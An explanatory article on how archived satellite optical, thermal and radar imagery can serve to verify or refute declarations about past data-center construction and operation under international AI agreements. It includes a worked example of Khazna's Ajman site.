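# Archived satellite and thermal imagery as evidence of past data-center activity

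## What archived imagery can be asked to prove

Archived satellite imagery consists of pictures of the Earth that space agencies, companies and governments have taken and kept. For a large data center (a site that houses thousands of computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them), the archive usually holds pictures from both construction and operation. Most of them record reflected sunlight, fewer record heat, and some record radar echoes. Analysts have long used dated series of images to work out what power plants and nuclear sites did in the past, and many of their methods also work for data centers.

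Suppose several states have agreed to limit the training of advanced AI systems, and one of them declares that a certain data center was idle or unfinished from April to June of last year. An inspector has reason to doubt this and starts work the following spring. No outsider monitored the site during those three months, and the only power meter belonged to the operator. A new satellite image can't show what happened then, so the inspector has only the images that already exist, whatever their dates, sharpness and cloud cover.

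To contradict the declaration, the inspector has to establish some or all of the following claims, which get harder as the list goes on.

1. The site existed, as a finished building, during the quarter.
2. It had a certain capacity. Capacity is the largest load the installed equipment can support, and load is the power a facility draws at a given moment, in megawatts (MW).
3. It had power, from the grid or from generators of its own.
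4. It ran at high load.
5. It did so throughout the quarter, including the hours when no satellite was looking.
6. The work was AI training, as opposed to any other computing.

How far down the list the inspector must go depends on the declaration. A clear image of a finished site refutes a declaration of "unfinished." "Idle" is a claim about load in every hour of the quarter, so one reliable image of the site at high load refutes it. Confirming it is much harder, because the machines could have run between images, however many show a cool site. If the agreement instead limits the total amount of computing, the accuser needs evidence about every hour, and a single hot image is only weak evidence of a violation.

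### Optical, thermal and radar images

An optical image records reflected sunlight and looks like a photograph from above. Its resolution is the width on the ground of one pixel. At ten metres, a pixel covers 100 square metres and blends a parked truck into the asphalt around it; at half a metre, 400 pixels cover the same area. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives about half a metre as the resolution needed to recognise data-center equipment. At that resolution, an analyst can identify the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers. Cooling towers shed heat mostly by evaporating water and appear from above as a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers, refrigeration units that blow air over coils, have grids of much smaller fans that become distinct only at resolutions finer than 30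 centimetres.

Thermal images record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit according to their temperature. They need no sunlight, so a satellite can take them at night. They are much coarser than optical images, partly because every telescope has an unavoidable blur that grows with the wavelength it collects. Thermal sensors mostly work near ten micrometres and visible light is near half a micrometre, so the same telescope blurs a thermal image about twenty times as much as a visible one. A thermal pixel will often combine radiation from the cooling equipment with radiation from roof, road and grass.

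Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work in the dark and through cloud. Metal frames, fences and transformers return strong echoes, which means a series of radar images can date a building's progress even through a wet season that leaves no usable optical images. Radar images carry no information about temperature.

Every kind of satellite image has a revisit time, the interval between chances to image the same place. A revisit time of eight days gives eleven chances in a quarter. If cloud spoils half of them, the inspector has five or six clear observations, each of which shows the site at a single instant.

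### Why heat follows electricity

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A chip stores next to no energy and moves nothing; the current that switches its transistors meets resistance and warms the silicon. A little energy leaves a server as light in optical cables, and most of that ends up warming something else in the same building. Fans and pumps set air and water moving, and friction turns the motion into heat as well. A facility that draws 50 MW therefore has to get rid of about 50 MW of heat, continuously, or its servers overheat. Engineers call this heat rejection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a single figure, about 10 MW, both for the electricity that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws and for the heat it sheds. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the computing speed of one H100, a widely used chip from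 Nvidia.)

A hypothetical data center has a capacity of 100 MW. At noon on a busy day, its servers and network equipment draw 60 MW, which is the IT power. Cooling, conversion losses and lighting take another 18 MW, so the load is 78 MW and the site sheds about 78 MW of heat. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power, or 78 / 60 = 1.3. On a quiet Sunday, the IT power might be 12 MW and everything else might draw 6 MW, for a load of 18 MW and a PUE of 1.5. The capacity is still 100 MW, and an optical image from that Sunday would probably look the same as one from the busy day.

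PUE, the ratio of a facility's total power use to the power used for computing, matters because heat indicates the total, while the inspector usually cares about the computing. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite an older estimate that cooling and ventilation take 25 to 40 percent of the electricity in air-cooled facilities on land. At Project Natick, Microsoft's experimental undersea data center, cooling took 3 percent. If cooling were the only overhead, the PUE would be 1.33 to 1.67 for the land facilities and 1.03 for Natick. A facility emitting 78 MW of heat could then be using anywhere from 47 to 76 MW for computing.

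Heat also leaves after a short delay. A thousand tonnes of cooling water that warms by five degrees absorbs about four and a half minutes of the example site's heat output, which is negligible over a quarter.

The heat a data center rejects closely matches its electrical load, but the brightness of a pixel in a thermal image is a much less reliable measure of that heat. A thermal sensor registers surface temperature, and the analyst has to infer megawatts from it. A cooling tower can carry off a great deal of heat in water vapor while its surfaces stay close to air temperature. Gas turbines on the site also add heat. A turbine that converts 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity releases 1.5 MW of heat for every megawatt it generates.

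### Which images bear on which claim

Optical and radar images are enough to show that a data center exists and to date its frame or roof, and they have already contradicted a developer. On April 21, 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged from later images that the steel neared completion only around August. Its analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", which the images can't rule out.

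Estimates of capacity also rely mostly on optical images, from which an analyst can count cooling units and substations and roughly estimate how much load they could support. The research group Epoch AI uses a method that gave about 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that imagery reveals little about the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation concedes that nobody can see chips through a roof but defends the broader estimates. Both positions seem right insofar as they concern different claims, because an upper limit on load is useful even when the actual load is unknown.

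It is hard to tell from optical images alone whether the site had power. They show transmission lines and transformers, unless the lines run underground or the substation is indoors, as it may be in hot countries. But a transformer looks the same with or without current in it. A thermal image can provide evidence of power as well as heat, since a cooling plant that gives off large amounts of heat must have power.

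Optical imagery usually reveals little about whether a data center was running at high load. The Federation's analyst concludes that it is better for tracking construction than operation, because little changes on the ground once a site is complete. Cars in the parking lot show only that staff came to work. Apart from the vapor that cooling towers give off in cold weather, the direct evidence of load is thermal, and even good thermal evidence shows only electricity use in general. For example, before servers arrive, contractors often test a new cooling system with load banks, which are large electric heaters that would be hard to tell apart from computers in satellite images.

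The claim about the whole quarter matters because the amount of computing depends on energy, which is load multiplied by time. The example site would use about 170 gigawatt-hours if it ran at 78 MW for 91 days, and about 39 if it ran at 18 MW. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a data center could be converted into an approximate count of the arithmetic operations its chips performed, though they expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. A few thermal images show load at only a few instants, so estimating energy from them requires an assumption about the hours in between. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give one possible basis for that assumption in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they say that a data center in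 use may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day because its chips and cooling run constantly. Similar readings at different hours would then be weak evidence of steady operation, but an operator who ran the site hard for only part of the week could produce the same readings if the satellite happened to pass at those times.

No archived image is direct evidence for the last claim, that the work was AI training. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Steady load is weak evidence because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, cryptocurrency mines and factories with continuous processes also draw power around the clock. Training does show up in rapid fluctuations in power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how a verifier with access to metered power could distinguish training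 from inference, which is the running of a finished model to answer users. In its illustration, training produces a regular beat of 0.9 cycles per second and inference produces none. Power-conversion or storage equipment between the chips and the meter can filter that beat out. Satellite images cannot capture it, because each one records a single instant and the cooling water spreads a second's variation over minutes. To conclude that the work was training, an analyst needs other evidence, such as who owned the chips and what they did with them.

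### Imagery in proposals for AI agreements

Most of this discussion comes from work on how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, which mostly treats satellites as a way to find data centers that a state has hidden, not as evidence of past activity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists satellite images as one way to detect both undeclared data centers and undeclared construction at declared ones. Wasil and colleagues class remote sensing among "national technical means", the arms-control term for satellites and other sensors that a state can use without the other side's permission. They call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for concealed sites because the heat is hard to mask, though their table of evasion techniques includes building underground and pumping heat into a large body of water.

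Other authors expect less of satellite imagery. Scher and Thiergart rate both visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible within a year, but they would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, since a state could split a training run across many small sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) class satellite and aerial images, including infrared, as supplementary mechanisms, meaning that they either can't complete any of the tasks verification requires or can clearly be circumvented. But they think satellites could help indirectly, because a state that puts a data center underwater to hide it may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and those companies' employees might talk.

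Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and sorted their measures by purpose. Six of the eight include satellite surveillance, all to detect hidden capacity and none to verify what chips at a known site are doing. The newest work on imagery, written by Teague and colleagues in September 2026, also concerns undeclared facilities, in this case on the seabed. They treat thermal images as evidence of operation and optical and radar images as evidence of construction, which is the division that matters here.

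A few sources point toward the other use, checking a declaration about a known site. Wasil and colleagues cite a case close to this one: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses satellite imagery to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why inspectors would want such a check. Physical inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring, which leaves only a declaration for the periods between visits.

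The clearest use for archived imagery is in checking an agreed shutdown. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a last resort in which states that don't trust chip monitoring power off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a similar provision, with continuous verification that the hardware stays off. Scher and Thiergart mention thermal imaging as a possible way to confirm that an operator has unplugged a whole data center. Archived thermal imagery is best suited to this case, because it only has to distinguish something like 78 MW from almost nothing. It is harder to check a site that keeps its ordinary servers running and claims to have switched off only its AI chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that outside evidence such as power draw or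 cooling could still work there, provided that the two kinds of chip differ substantially in the resources they need.

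## Finding the images: which satellites, which dates, how much detail

A search of the archives starts with a place and a period. For the place, the inspector needs coordinates and an outline that includes the cooling equipment and substations as well as the main halls. The outline should be generous because the images are slightly misaligned with the map. *HotSat-1, 2023 archive*, a page on UP42's marketplace for one set of thermal images, gives a position error of up to 30 metres for 90% of points, enough to make a row of chillers appear in the parking lot next door.

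Catalogues usually list images in Universal Time, so an image taken over the United Arab Emirates at 1:30 a.m. local time on June 1 appears under 21:30 on May 31. The inspector should collect images from several months on either side of the disputed quarter, since a reading from that quarter means little without others to compare it with.

The next step is to list every archive that might hold relevant images. For free images, the Federation of American Scientists points to Google Earth Pro, the European Space Agency's Copernicus program and NASA's Earthdata. Commercial operators sell images through their own catalogues and through resellers. Both are worth checking, because a reseller may carry only some of a satellite's images.

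### The main archives

*Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tabulates the resolution, revisit time and first year of many of these satellites. Its figures are a few years old, and some are wrong. It gives a revisit time of 20 days for VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites that scans the whole Earth every day, and it lists WorldView-4, which failed in 2019, as a working satellite. The table below updates the figures. "Hour" means local solar time.

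| Source | Type | Resolution | Revisit time | First year | Usual hour | Access and status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Optical | 15–30 m | 8 days together | 2013 | About 10 a.m. | Free; working |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Thermal | 100 m (30 m pixels in the files) | 8 days by day; night mostly on request | 2013; older Landsats from 1982 | About 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. | Free; working |
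| ASTER | Optical and thermal | 15 m; 90 m | 16 days at best | 2000 | About 10:30 a.m., earlier since 2020 | Free; host satellite near its end, so check the last thermal date |
| ECOSTRESS | Thermal | About 70 m | 1–5 days, irregular | 2018 | Any hour | Free; on the International Space Station |
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | 5 days | 2015 | About 10:30 a.m. | Free; working |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | About 5 by 20 m | 12 days per satellite | 2014 | About 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | Free; working |
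| VIIRS | Thermal and night lights | 375–750 m | Twice a day | 2011 | About 1:30 a.m. and p.m. | Free; working |
| Planet | Optical | 3 m (PlanetScope); under 1 m (SkySat) | Daily; SkySat on order | 2016; 2013 | Mostly morning | Paid; working |
| Vantor (formerly Maxar) | Optical | 0.3–0.5 m | 1–2 days | 2007 | Mostly late morning | Paid; working |
| Airbus | Optical | 0.3–0.5 m (Pléiades); 1.5 m (SPOT) | 1–3 days | 2012 | About 10:30 a.m. | Paid; working |
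| KOMPSAT-3A | Optical and thermal | 0.55 m; 5.5 m | 3 days | 2015 | About 1:30 p.m. and a.m. | Optical on sale; thermal doubtful |
| Hydrosat | Thermal | 30 m pixels | Depends on a growing fleet | 2024 | Differs by scene | Paid; working |
| SatVu HotSat-1 | Thermal | 3.5 m | 1–2 days at 40° latitude | June–December 2023 | Day or night | Paid; dead |
| SatVu HotSat-2 | Thermal | 3.5 m | On order | April 2026 | Day or night | Paid; working |

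An image's pixels can be smaller than the finest detail the sensor recorded. Landsat's thermal sensor measures at about 100 metres, and the processing software then resamples the data to 30-metre pixels to match the optical bands, without adding any detail. Hydrosat, a company that flies thermal satellites, also advertises a 30-metre pixel size, so a buyer should ask what resolution its sensor measures at.

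Most of these satellites pass over a given place at about the same solar time on each visit because they fly in sun-synchronous orbits. Even ten years of daytime Landsat images of a data center will therefore all be from mid-morning. Among the free thermal sources, ECOSTRESS is the useful exception. It is mounted on the Space Station, whose orbit is not sun-synchronous, so its passes gradually shift through all hours of the day and night. But the Station never goes far north or south, so ECOSTRESS has no images of Scandinavia.

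The sharpest thermal satellites get much of their detail from using shorter wavelengths. Landsat's thermal sensor works at around 11 micrometres, while HotSat and KOMPSAT-3A use the mid-wave infrared, between about 3 and 5 micrometres, where a telescope of the same size blurs less. KOMPSAT-3A has an 80-centimetre telescope and flies at 528 kilometres, according to eoPortal's *KOMPSAT-3A (Korea Multi-Purpose Satellite-3A) / Arirang-3A*. With that telescope at that height, the minimum blur on the ground works out at about 3 metres for a wavelength of 4 micrometres and 8 metres for 10 micrometres. In daylight, however, mid-wave sensors also pick up sunlight reflected from roofs. To limit this, HotSat-1 recorded only the longer part of its band by day, from 4.5 to 4.95 micrometres.

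### Why nobody can fill a gap afterwards

Paying a satellite operator to photograph a site, which the industry calls tasking, only works for future dates. The number of images available from a past period depends on how each satellite collects images.

Landsat and the two Sentinels record nearly all land on a fixed plan, whether or not anyone has requested an image. They can do this because they image a wide strip; one Landsat scene is about 185 kilometres across. The satellites with the finest detail have a narrow view and must be pointed at chosen places. A HotSat-1 frame measures 4.5 by 3.5 kilometres, so covering a single Landsat scene would take about 2,100 of them. Operators therefore record mainly what customers have ordered, along with some places whose images they expect to sell later. Their archives tend to hold many images of sites that were already famous and few of sites that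 nobody was asking about, which would probably include an undeclared data center.

The revisit time quoted for these satellites is how often they could image a site, and the operator may not have used those chances. KOMPSAT-3A repeats its ground track every 28 days and reaches its advertised three-day revisit by tilting sideways, which reduces detail. UP42 gives HotSat-1's resolution as 3.5 metres straight down and 6.8 metres at 45 degrees, so a pixel in the tilted image covers nearly four times as much ground. The inspector should check each image's viewing angle in the catalogue before buying it.

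The Federation's analyst found historical optical images easier to obtain than current ones because sellers release older images more readily.

### The missing years of fine thermal images

SatVu, a London company, launched HotSat-1 in June 2023. The BBC's *HotSat-1* reported that the satellite's camera stopped working six months later and that the company planned to launch a replacement in 2025. The replacement launched on March 30, 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) includes an April 25 image of a refinery in Cuba, and SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* reports that regular operation began on June 29. SatVu can therefore sell images from a few months of 2023, which UP42 describes as "limited archive data", but none from the following 28 months or so.

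The 2023 images include at least one site similar to a data center. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes a HotSat-1 image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. But most of the recent building of large AI data centers fell within the 28 months when no SatVu satellite was working. Colossus was drawing grid power by May 2025, and Khazna put up the frame and most of the roof at Ajman that year.

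A satellite capable of thermal images between 3 and 10 metres was in orbit throughout the gap. KOMPSAT-3A, a South Korean government satellite, was launched in March 2015 with a 5.5-metre mid-wave sensor. UN-SPIDER's *KOMPSAT-3A / Arirang-3A*, a page from the United Nations program on space data for disaster response, calls it the first civilian satellite with a high-resolution sensor of this type. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* entry still listed it as operational in February 2026. Payload, a space-industry newsletter, left it out when it wrote after HotSat-1's loss that other thermal sensors in orbit offered a hundred metres or coarser.

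It is less clear whether an outsider can buy those infrared images. UP42's *KOMPSAT-3A* offers a catalogue going back to 2015, but only of optical images. EOS Data Analytics' *KOMPSAT 3/3A Satellite Images* describes the same optical products, and SkyWatch's *SIIS* lists prices only for those. However, Geoimage's *KOMPSAT-3A*, from an Australian reseller, advertises infrared data at 5.5 metres. South Korean researchers have had some of the infrared data, since *Improvement of Mid-Wave Infrared Image Visibility Using Edge Information* describes a way to sharpen KOMPSAT-3A's infrared images with its optical ones.

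An inspector should ask SI Imaging Services, KOMPSAT-3A's exclusive distributor, whether it sells thermal images for the coordinates and dates in question. Until the distributor says otherwise, it is safest to assume that no thermal image at 3 to 10 metres from January 2024 to late April 2026 is on open sale. KOMPSAT-3A's successor does little to change this. According to eoPortal's *KOMPSAT-7 (Korea Multi-Purpose Satellite-7) / Arirang 7*, it launched on December 1, 2025, was still being tested in June 2026, and is meant to supply South Korean government and institutional users.

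Coarser thermal images do exist for those years, from Landsat, ECOSTRESS and Hydrosat, whose first satellite launched in 2024. On July 1, 2026, Hydrosat opened a searchable portal and said that its satellites had collected more than 500 million square kilometres of images (Hydrosat, 2026). Spread evenly, they would cover the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land between three and four times. Coverage is probably uneven, since many of Hydrosat's customers are in farming, so a data center surrounded by irrigated fields may have a much longer record than one in a desert.

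The same company has announced finer sensors. Hydrosat (2026) described a planned constellation, Osiris, that would combine high-resolution thermal images with daily revisits. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports a companion program meant for governments' own surveillance. Both would help a future inspector look back at the late 2020s, but they add nothing to the record for 2024 and 2025.

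### What governments may hold

Some governments may have better images of those years. The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) reports that the United States "is thought to have" satellites with powerful thermal sensors, and that it shares the images only within the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is weak evidence, because the newspaper is repeating a common belief and gives no resolution, dates or targets. The belief is probably right, though, since South Korea has had a 5.5-metre thermal sensor in orbit since 2015. South Korea's is the only government archive of high-resolution thermal images that outsiders can be sure exists.

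A secret archive has the same limits as a commercial one. Controllers also have to choose where to point a spy satellite with a narrow view, and in early 2024 they had missile sites and shipyards to look at. They may have imaged a rival's largest data centers regularly and never looked at a medium-sized one. States do keep such pictures for a long time. In 1995, for example, the United States released its spy-satellite photographs from 1960 to 1972. An inspector could not wait decades and would need a government willing to hand over images during the dispute.

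A treaty inspector's nationality can limit access even to commercial images. The National reports that SatVu wants to make its images available to everyone except countries under British trade embargoes, such as Russia. An inspector from one of those countries would have to rely on colleagues from elsewhere to buy them.

### Sorting by cloud, detail and hour

When discarding images, beginners lose the most by filtering too strictly on cloud cover. Catalogues give one cloud percentage for each scene, but a Landsat scene covers about 33,000 square kilometres and a data center perhaps half of one. A scene with 70 percent cloud may therefore show the site clearly, while one with 5 percent may have cloud over the roof. It is better to set a loose filter and look at the preview for every date. Thermal images need extra care, because thin high cloud that hardly shows in the optical bands can still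 make the ground look colder than it is.

Neighbouring scenes overlap, so one pass often produces two files that both contain the site, and these should be counted as one observation. Neighbouring tracks also overlap, and a site in the shared strip gets more observations because it is imaged from both tracks.

The resolution needed depends on the claim. Ten-metre Sentinel-2 images are detailed enough to narrow down when a building got its roof, but not to count its cooling units. For thermal images, the time of day often matters as much as the resolution, because at night the sun isn't heating the roofs and asphalt around the equipment.

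The free archive is weakest at night. According to NASA's account of the program, Landsat's instruments stay on as the satellite crosses the dark side of the Earth, so night coverage depends on whether the data is recorded. Mostly it is recorded only on request. The program has a yearly campaign for active volcanoes, systematic night coverage of Yellowstone, and regular requests for wildfire zones, gas-export terminals and particular cities. A data center has a night-time Landsat record mainly if it lies near one of these. A user can check quickly in the EarthExplorer catalogue by selecting the dataset "Landsat Collection 2 Level-1" and then "Night" under the additional criteria.

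Anyone may ask Landsat to image a site on future nights, and the resulting images become public. The volcano campaign grew out of a list that one researcher gave to the scientist who plans Landsat's imaging. The parties to an AI agreement could submit a similar list of declared data centers, so that night images would exist before anyone needed them. Landsat's planners consider whether a request serves science and other users, so they might turn such a list down. The researcher who supplied the volcano list also found that winter nights are best for spotting warm features at Yellowstone, because the surrounding ground is coldest then. The same should be true for cooling equipment, so winter nights are probably the ones to request first.

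If nobody requested an image for a past night, the free options are ECOSTRESS, which collected images on irregular dates, and VIIRS, which passes every night at about 1:30 a.m. A VIIRS thermal pixel is at least 375 metres wide and covers at least 14 hectares, more than the 10 hectares that Khazna announced for its whole facility at Ajman.

### What the images cost

Images from Landsat, the Sentinels, ASTER, ECOSTRESS and VIIRS are free. Google Earth Pro also shows some high-resolution images for free, but the user can't choose the dates. The Federation puts the price of commercial optical images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars.

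The minimum order often affects the cost more than the rate does. SkyWatch lists archived KOMPSAT-3A images at $10 per square kilometre, a little below the Federation's range, with a minimum of 25 square kilometres. The smallest order therefore costs $250, and a buyer who needs only Ajman's 0.1 square kilometres pays for 250 times that area. Ten dates would cost $2,500. Archived images are much cheaper than new ones. At UP42, archived images from the same satellite cost 800 credits per square kilometre with a minimum of 10 square kilometres, and new images cost 1,800 with a minimum of 50, so the smallest new order costs about eleven times as much as the smallest archive order.

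Prices for thermal images are harder to find. Hydrosat sells by subscription or by single scene, and UP42 asks buyers of HotSat-1 images to get in touch. Cost could be a serious obstacle for a university group or a newspaper trying to check a dozen sites over several years, though not for an inspectorate with a government budget.

### A worked count: Ajman in the summer of 2025

The Federation's study of Khazna's data center in Ajman gives the site's coordinates (25.39° N, 55.58° E) and the date of every image used. Suppose an inspector searches for images of the site from the 90 days between May 28 and August 25, 2025. Builders were still working there, so there was no computing to detect, but that does not affect the number of images.

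| Archive | Expected in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical, 10 m | 18 passes |
| Landsat 8 and 9, optical and thermal by day | 11 or 12 passes |
| Landsat thermal by night | None, unless someone made a request |
| Sentinel-1, radar | 7 or 8 passes per satellite, from each viewing direction |
| ECOSTRESS, thermal, about 70 m | Perhaps 20 to 30, at scattered hours |
| VIIRS, thermal, 375 m | About 180 per satellite |
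| High-resolution optical images in the Federation's chronology | 3 (May 28, June 10, August 22) |
| SatVu, thermal, 3.5 m | None |

Except in the last two rows, these numbers are 90 days divided by the revisit time, so they estimate how many images the inspector should find in a catalogue. The actual count could be lower if an instrument was off or a file is missing, and higher if Ajman lies where two tracks overlap. Clouds should spoil few of the optical images in a Gulf summer, although dust and humid air will degrade some. Over Memphis in winter, clouds might spoil half.

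The inspector would have about 30 free optical passes at 10 to 30 metre resolution, all from mid-morning, and 11 or 12 daytime thermal images in which one measured pixel covers a tenth of the announced facility. There are three sharp images, the last two taken 73 days apart. Commercial archives probably hold more, and Planet sells daily 3-metre coverage that could fill much of that gap.

Moving the search to January 1 to March 31, 2025, also 90 days, changes only the high-resolution results. Landsat and Sentinel-2 would have passed over just as often, because their schedules don't depend on what is being built below. The Federation's chronology has no high-resolution image from the 138 days between November 16, 2024, and April 3, 2025. Its analyst chose images to illustrate milestones, so the free archive may contain others from that winter. If it doesn't, the inspector has to buy them from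 a satellite operator that had a reason to photograph the Ajman building site in early 2025.

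## Dating the construction and the power supply

A data center can't run without electricity, cooling equipment, and a roof over its servers. An inspector who can show that one of these was missing on a certain day has shown that the site was idle that day. Optical images are good for proving such absences.

### Bounding a date between two images

Satellites rarely photograph a site on the day something happens there, so archived images usually give only a range of dates, from the last image without a feature to the first image with it. If the cooling units are missing on May 10 and in place on June 4, the contractor delivered them during those 25 days, and closer study of the two images won't narrow the range.

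If the cooling units are missing from a May 10 image and visible in one from June 4, the inspector should use May 10 to argue that the site could not have run before a certain date, and June 4 to argue that the units were in place by a certain date. When several features matter, the inspector takes the last date on which each was seen to be missing and uses the latest. For example, if the roof was last missing on February 3, the substation on April 18 and the cooling units on May 10, the site can't have run before May 10 unless the operator brought in temporary equipment.

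Free, coarse images often date a change better than sharp ones, which may be months apart. In clear weather, Sentinel-2 images date a change to within five days. If cloud spoils half the passes at random, the clear images are ten days apart on average, but the window for a change averages about 15 days because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Sharp images help explain what the coarse ones show.

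*Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training webinar from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, presents free scripts that download Sentinel-2 images of a chosen site for two periods. One option changes how the scripts blend images to get around cloud. A blended image may combine pixels from different days, so single-date images are better for dating a change.

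Assuming steady work between two images is also risky. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks large data centers, work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. An analyst who projected the earlier pace forward would have expected the buildings too soon.

### The stages of construction

The Federation of American Scientists divides data center construction into eight stages. In the table below, the resolutions for cooling units and substations come from the Federation and Epoch AI, and the others are estimates based on the objects' size.

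| Stage | What appears from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the site | Bare soil, new tracks, fences | 10 m |
| Laying out the halls | Outline of the plot, internal roads | 10 m for the outline, about 1 m for the roads |
| Foundations | A dark base layer, then pale slabs | About 1 m |
| Steel frame | Thin lines and their shadows | 0.5 m |
| Roof | A large, even, often white surface | 10 m |
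| Cladding (outer walls) | Very little, except in tilted images | 0.5 m, tilted |
| Cooling units, generators, substations | Rows of boxes, fans, metal frames | 0.5 m; 0.3 m or finer for the fans on a chiller |
| Commissioning (testing and switching on) | Nothing reliable | None is enough |

Later stages of construction can be visible in coarser imagery than earlier ones. Khazna's site in Ajman covers about 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels, so a new roof there is easy to see. The steel that supports the roof is much harder to see, because the beams are narrower than a half-metre pixel and show up mainly through their shadows and their contrast with the slab.

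Large buildings can also be at several stages of construction at once, since crews often work from one end to the other. It is safer to record a stage for each part of a building than for the whole site. An inspector can also lay a developer's site plan over a dated image to see which of the planned buildings stood on that date. The Center for Progressive Reform's trainers demonstrate the technique on a map, stretching the plan until its roads and property lines match.

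The Federation's analyst points out that during construction, a data center's foundations sometimes show how many rows of server racks the builders are preparing for. The roof then hides the foundations permanently, so this evidence appears only in images from the weeks before the roof went on.

### Ajman, image by image

On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had "broken ground" at Ajman on a data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and satellite images support this. An image from May 3, 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14 shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it, which a sharper image from November 16 shows was the beginning of a paved road. Work on the plot therefore began between May 3 and October 14, and free Sentinel-2 images from that summer would probably narrow this 164-day window to a week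 or two.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna claimed that the steel was complete. This claim is harder to test because the nearest image in the Federation's series was taken 18 days earlier. Much of the eastern end was still bare ground in that image, so the claim is very unlikely to be true, but an earlier image can't strictly refute it.

Later images, from May 28 and June 10, show pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the dark base layer. On August 22 the frame was nearly complete, but the foundation was still exposed at the eastern end of the main building. Builders don't normally take a frame down halfway through a project, so a frame with a gap in August also had one in April. The same reasoning works for most features of a building, so an image taken months after a claim can be enough to disprove it.

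Khazna may have been counting only part of the building, since it referred to an "initial project phase" in the same month. Either way, the halls could not have housed working servers without a roof, so the site was idle through at least August 22.

The images also showed that the company could not meet its first timetable. In October 2024 it had promised that the site would be "operational by Q3 2025", and on August 22 only 39 days of that quarter remained. By then, Khazna had already changed its forecast for the initial phase to December 2026. The Federation puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, which would end between April 2026 and April 2027 if counted from October 2024. A Sentinel-2 image from November 13, 2025, shows much of the roof in place.

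If the United Arab Emirates had declared the site unfinished for the second quarter of 2025, archived images would have confirmed it. The check would have been free, because the Federation's images all came from Google Earth and the Copernicus program.

### Why a finished building may not be running

After the exterior is complete, contractors still have to install and connect the racks and test the cooling and power systems, all of which happens indoors. Delivery trucks may appear in an image, but trucks come to every large building.

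Epoch AI writes that newly installed cooling equipment indicates how much IT power a site is using, though with wide error bars. This assumes that installed equipment is in use, which is reasonable for a commercial site. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and few owners would leave them idle. The assumption fails under an agreement that limits AI training, because a state that complies may leave a complete site switched off, and its buildings look the same from above as those of a state that cheats. Epoch AI sometimes supplements satellite images with video and thermal images from drones to determine when a site is operating.

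Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) includes an image of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from September 26, 2025, and describes two of the site's buildings as "likely fully operational". An optical image can't confirm that a building is fully operational.

According to the same page, the largest sites come online in stages, so visible construction is poor evidence that a site is idle. In an October 2025 image of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the Federation's analyst found an unpaved lot of white containers that they judged was probably used for storage or construction. The supercomputer next to it had been running for about a year or more. An inspector therefore has to date each building separately.

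### Recognising the power supply

From above, a substation usually looks like a flat gray lot with metal frames, boxes and thin bars. Its transformers reduce the voltage of grid power for local use. A switchyard looks similar but has no transformers, because it only redirects power. In China, according to Epoch AI, substations often sit inside plain rectangular buildings with cables coming out.

Nearby equipment may also belong to someone else. The Ajman image from May 2024, taken before the project was public, shows the local utility's power station in a white-roofed building northwest of the plot. The image can't show whether the station was meant to supply the data center. An analyst who assumed it was would date the data center's power supply to before the data center existed.

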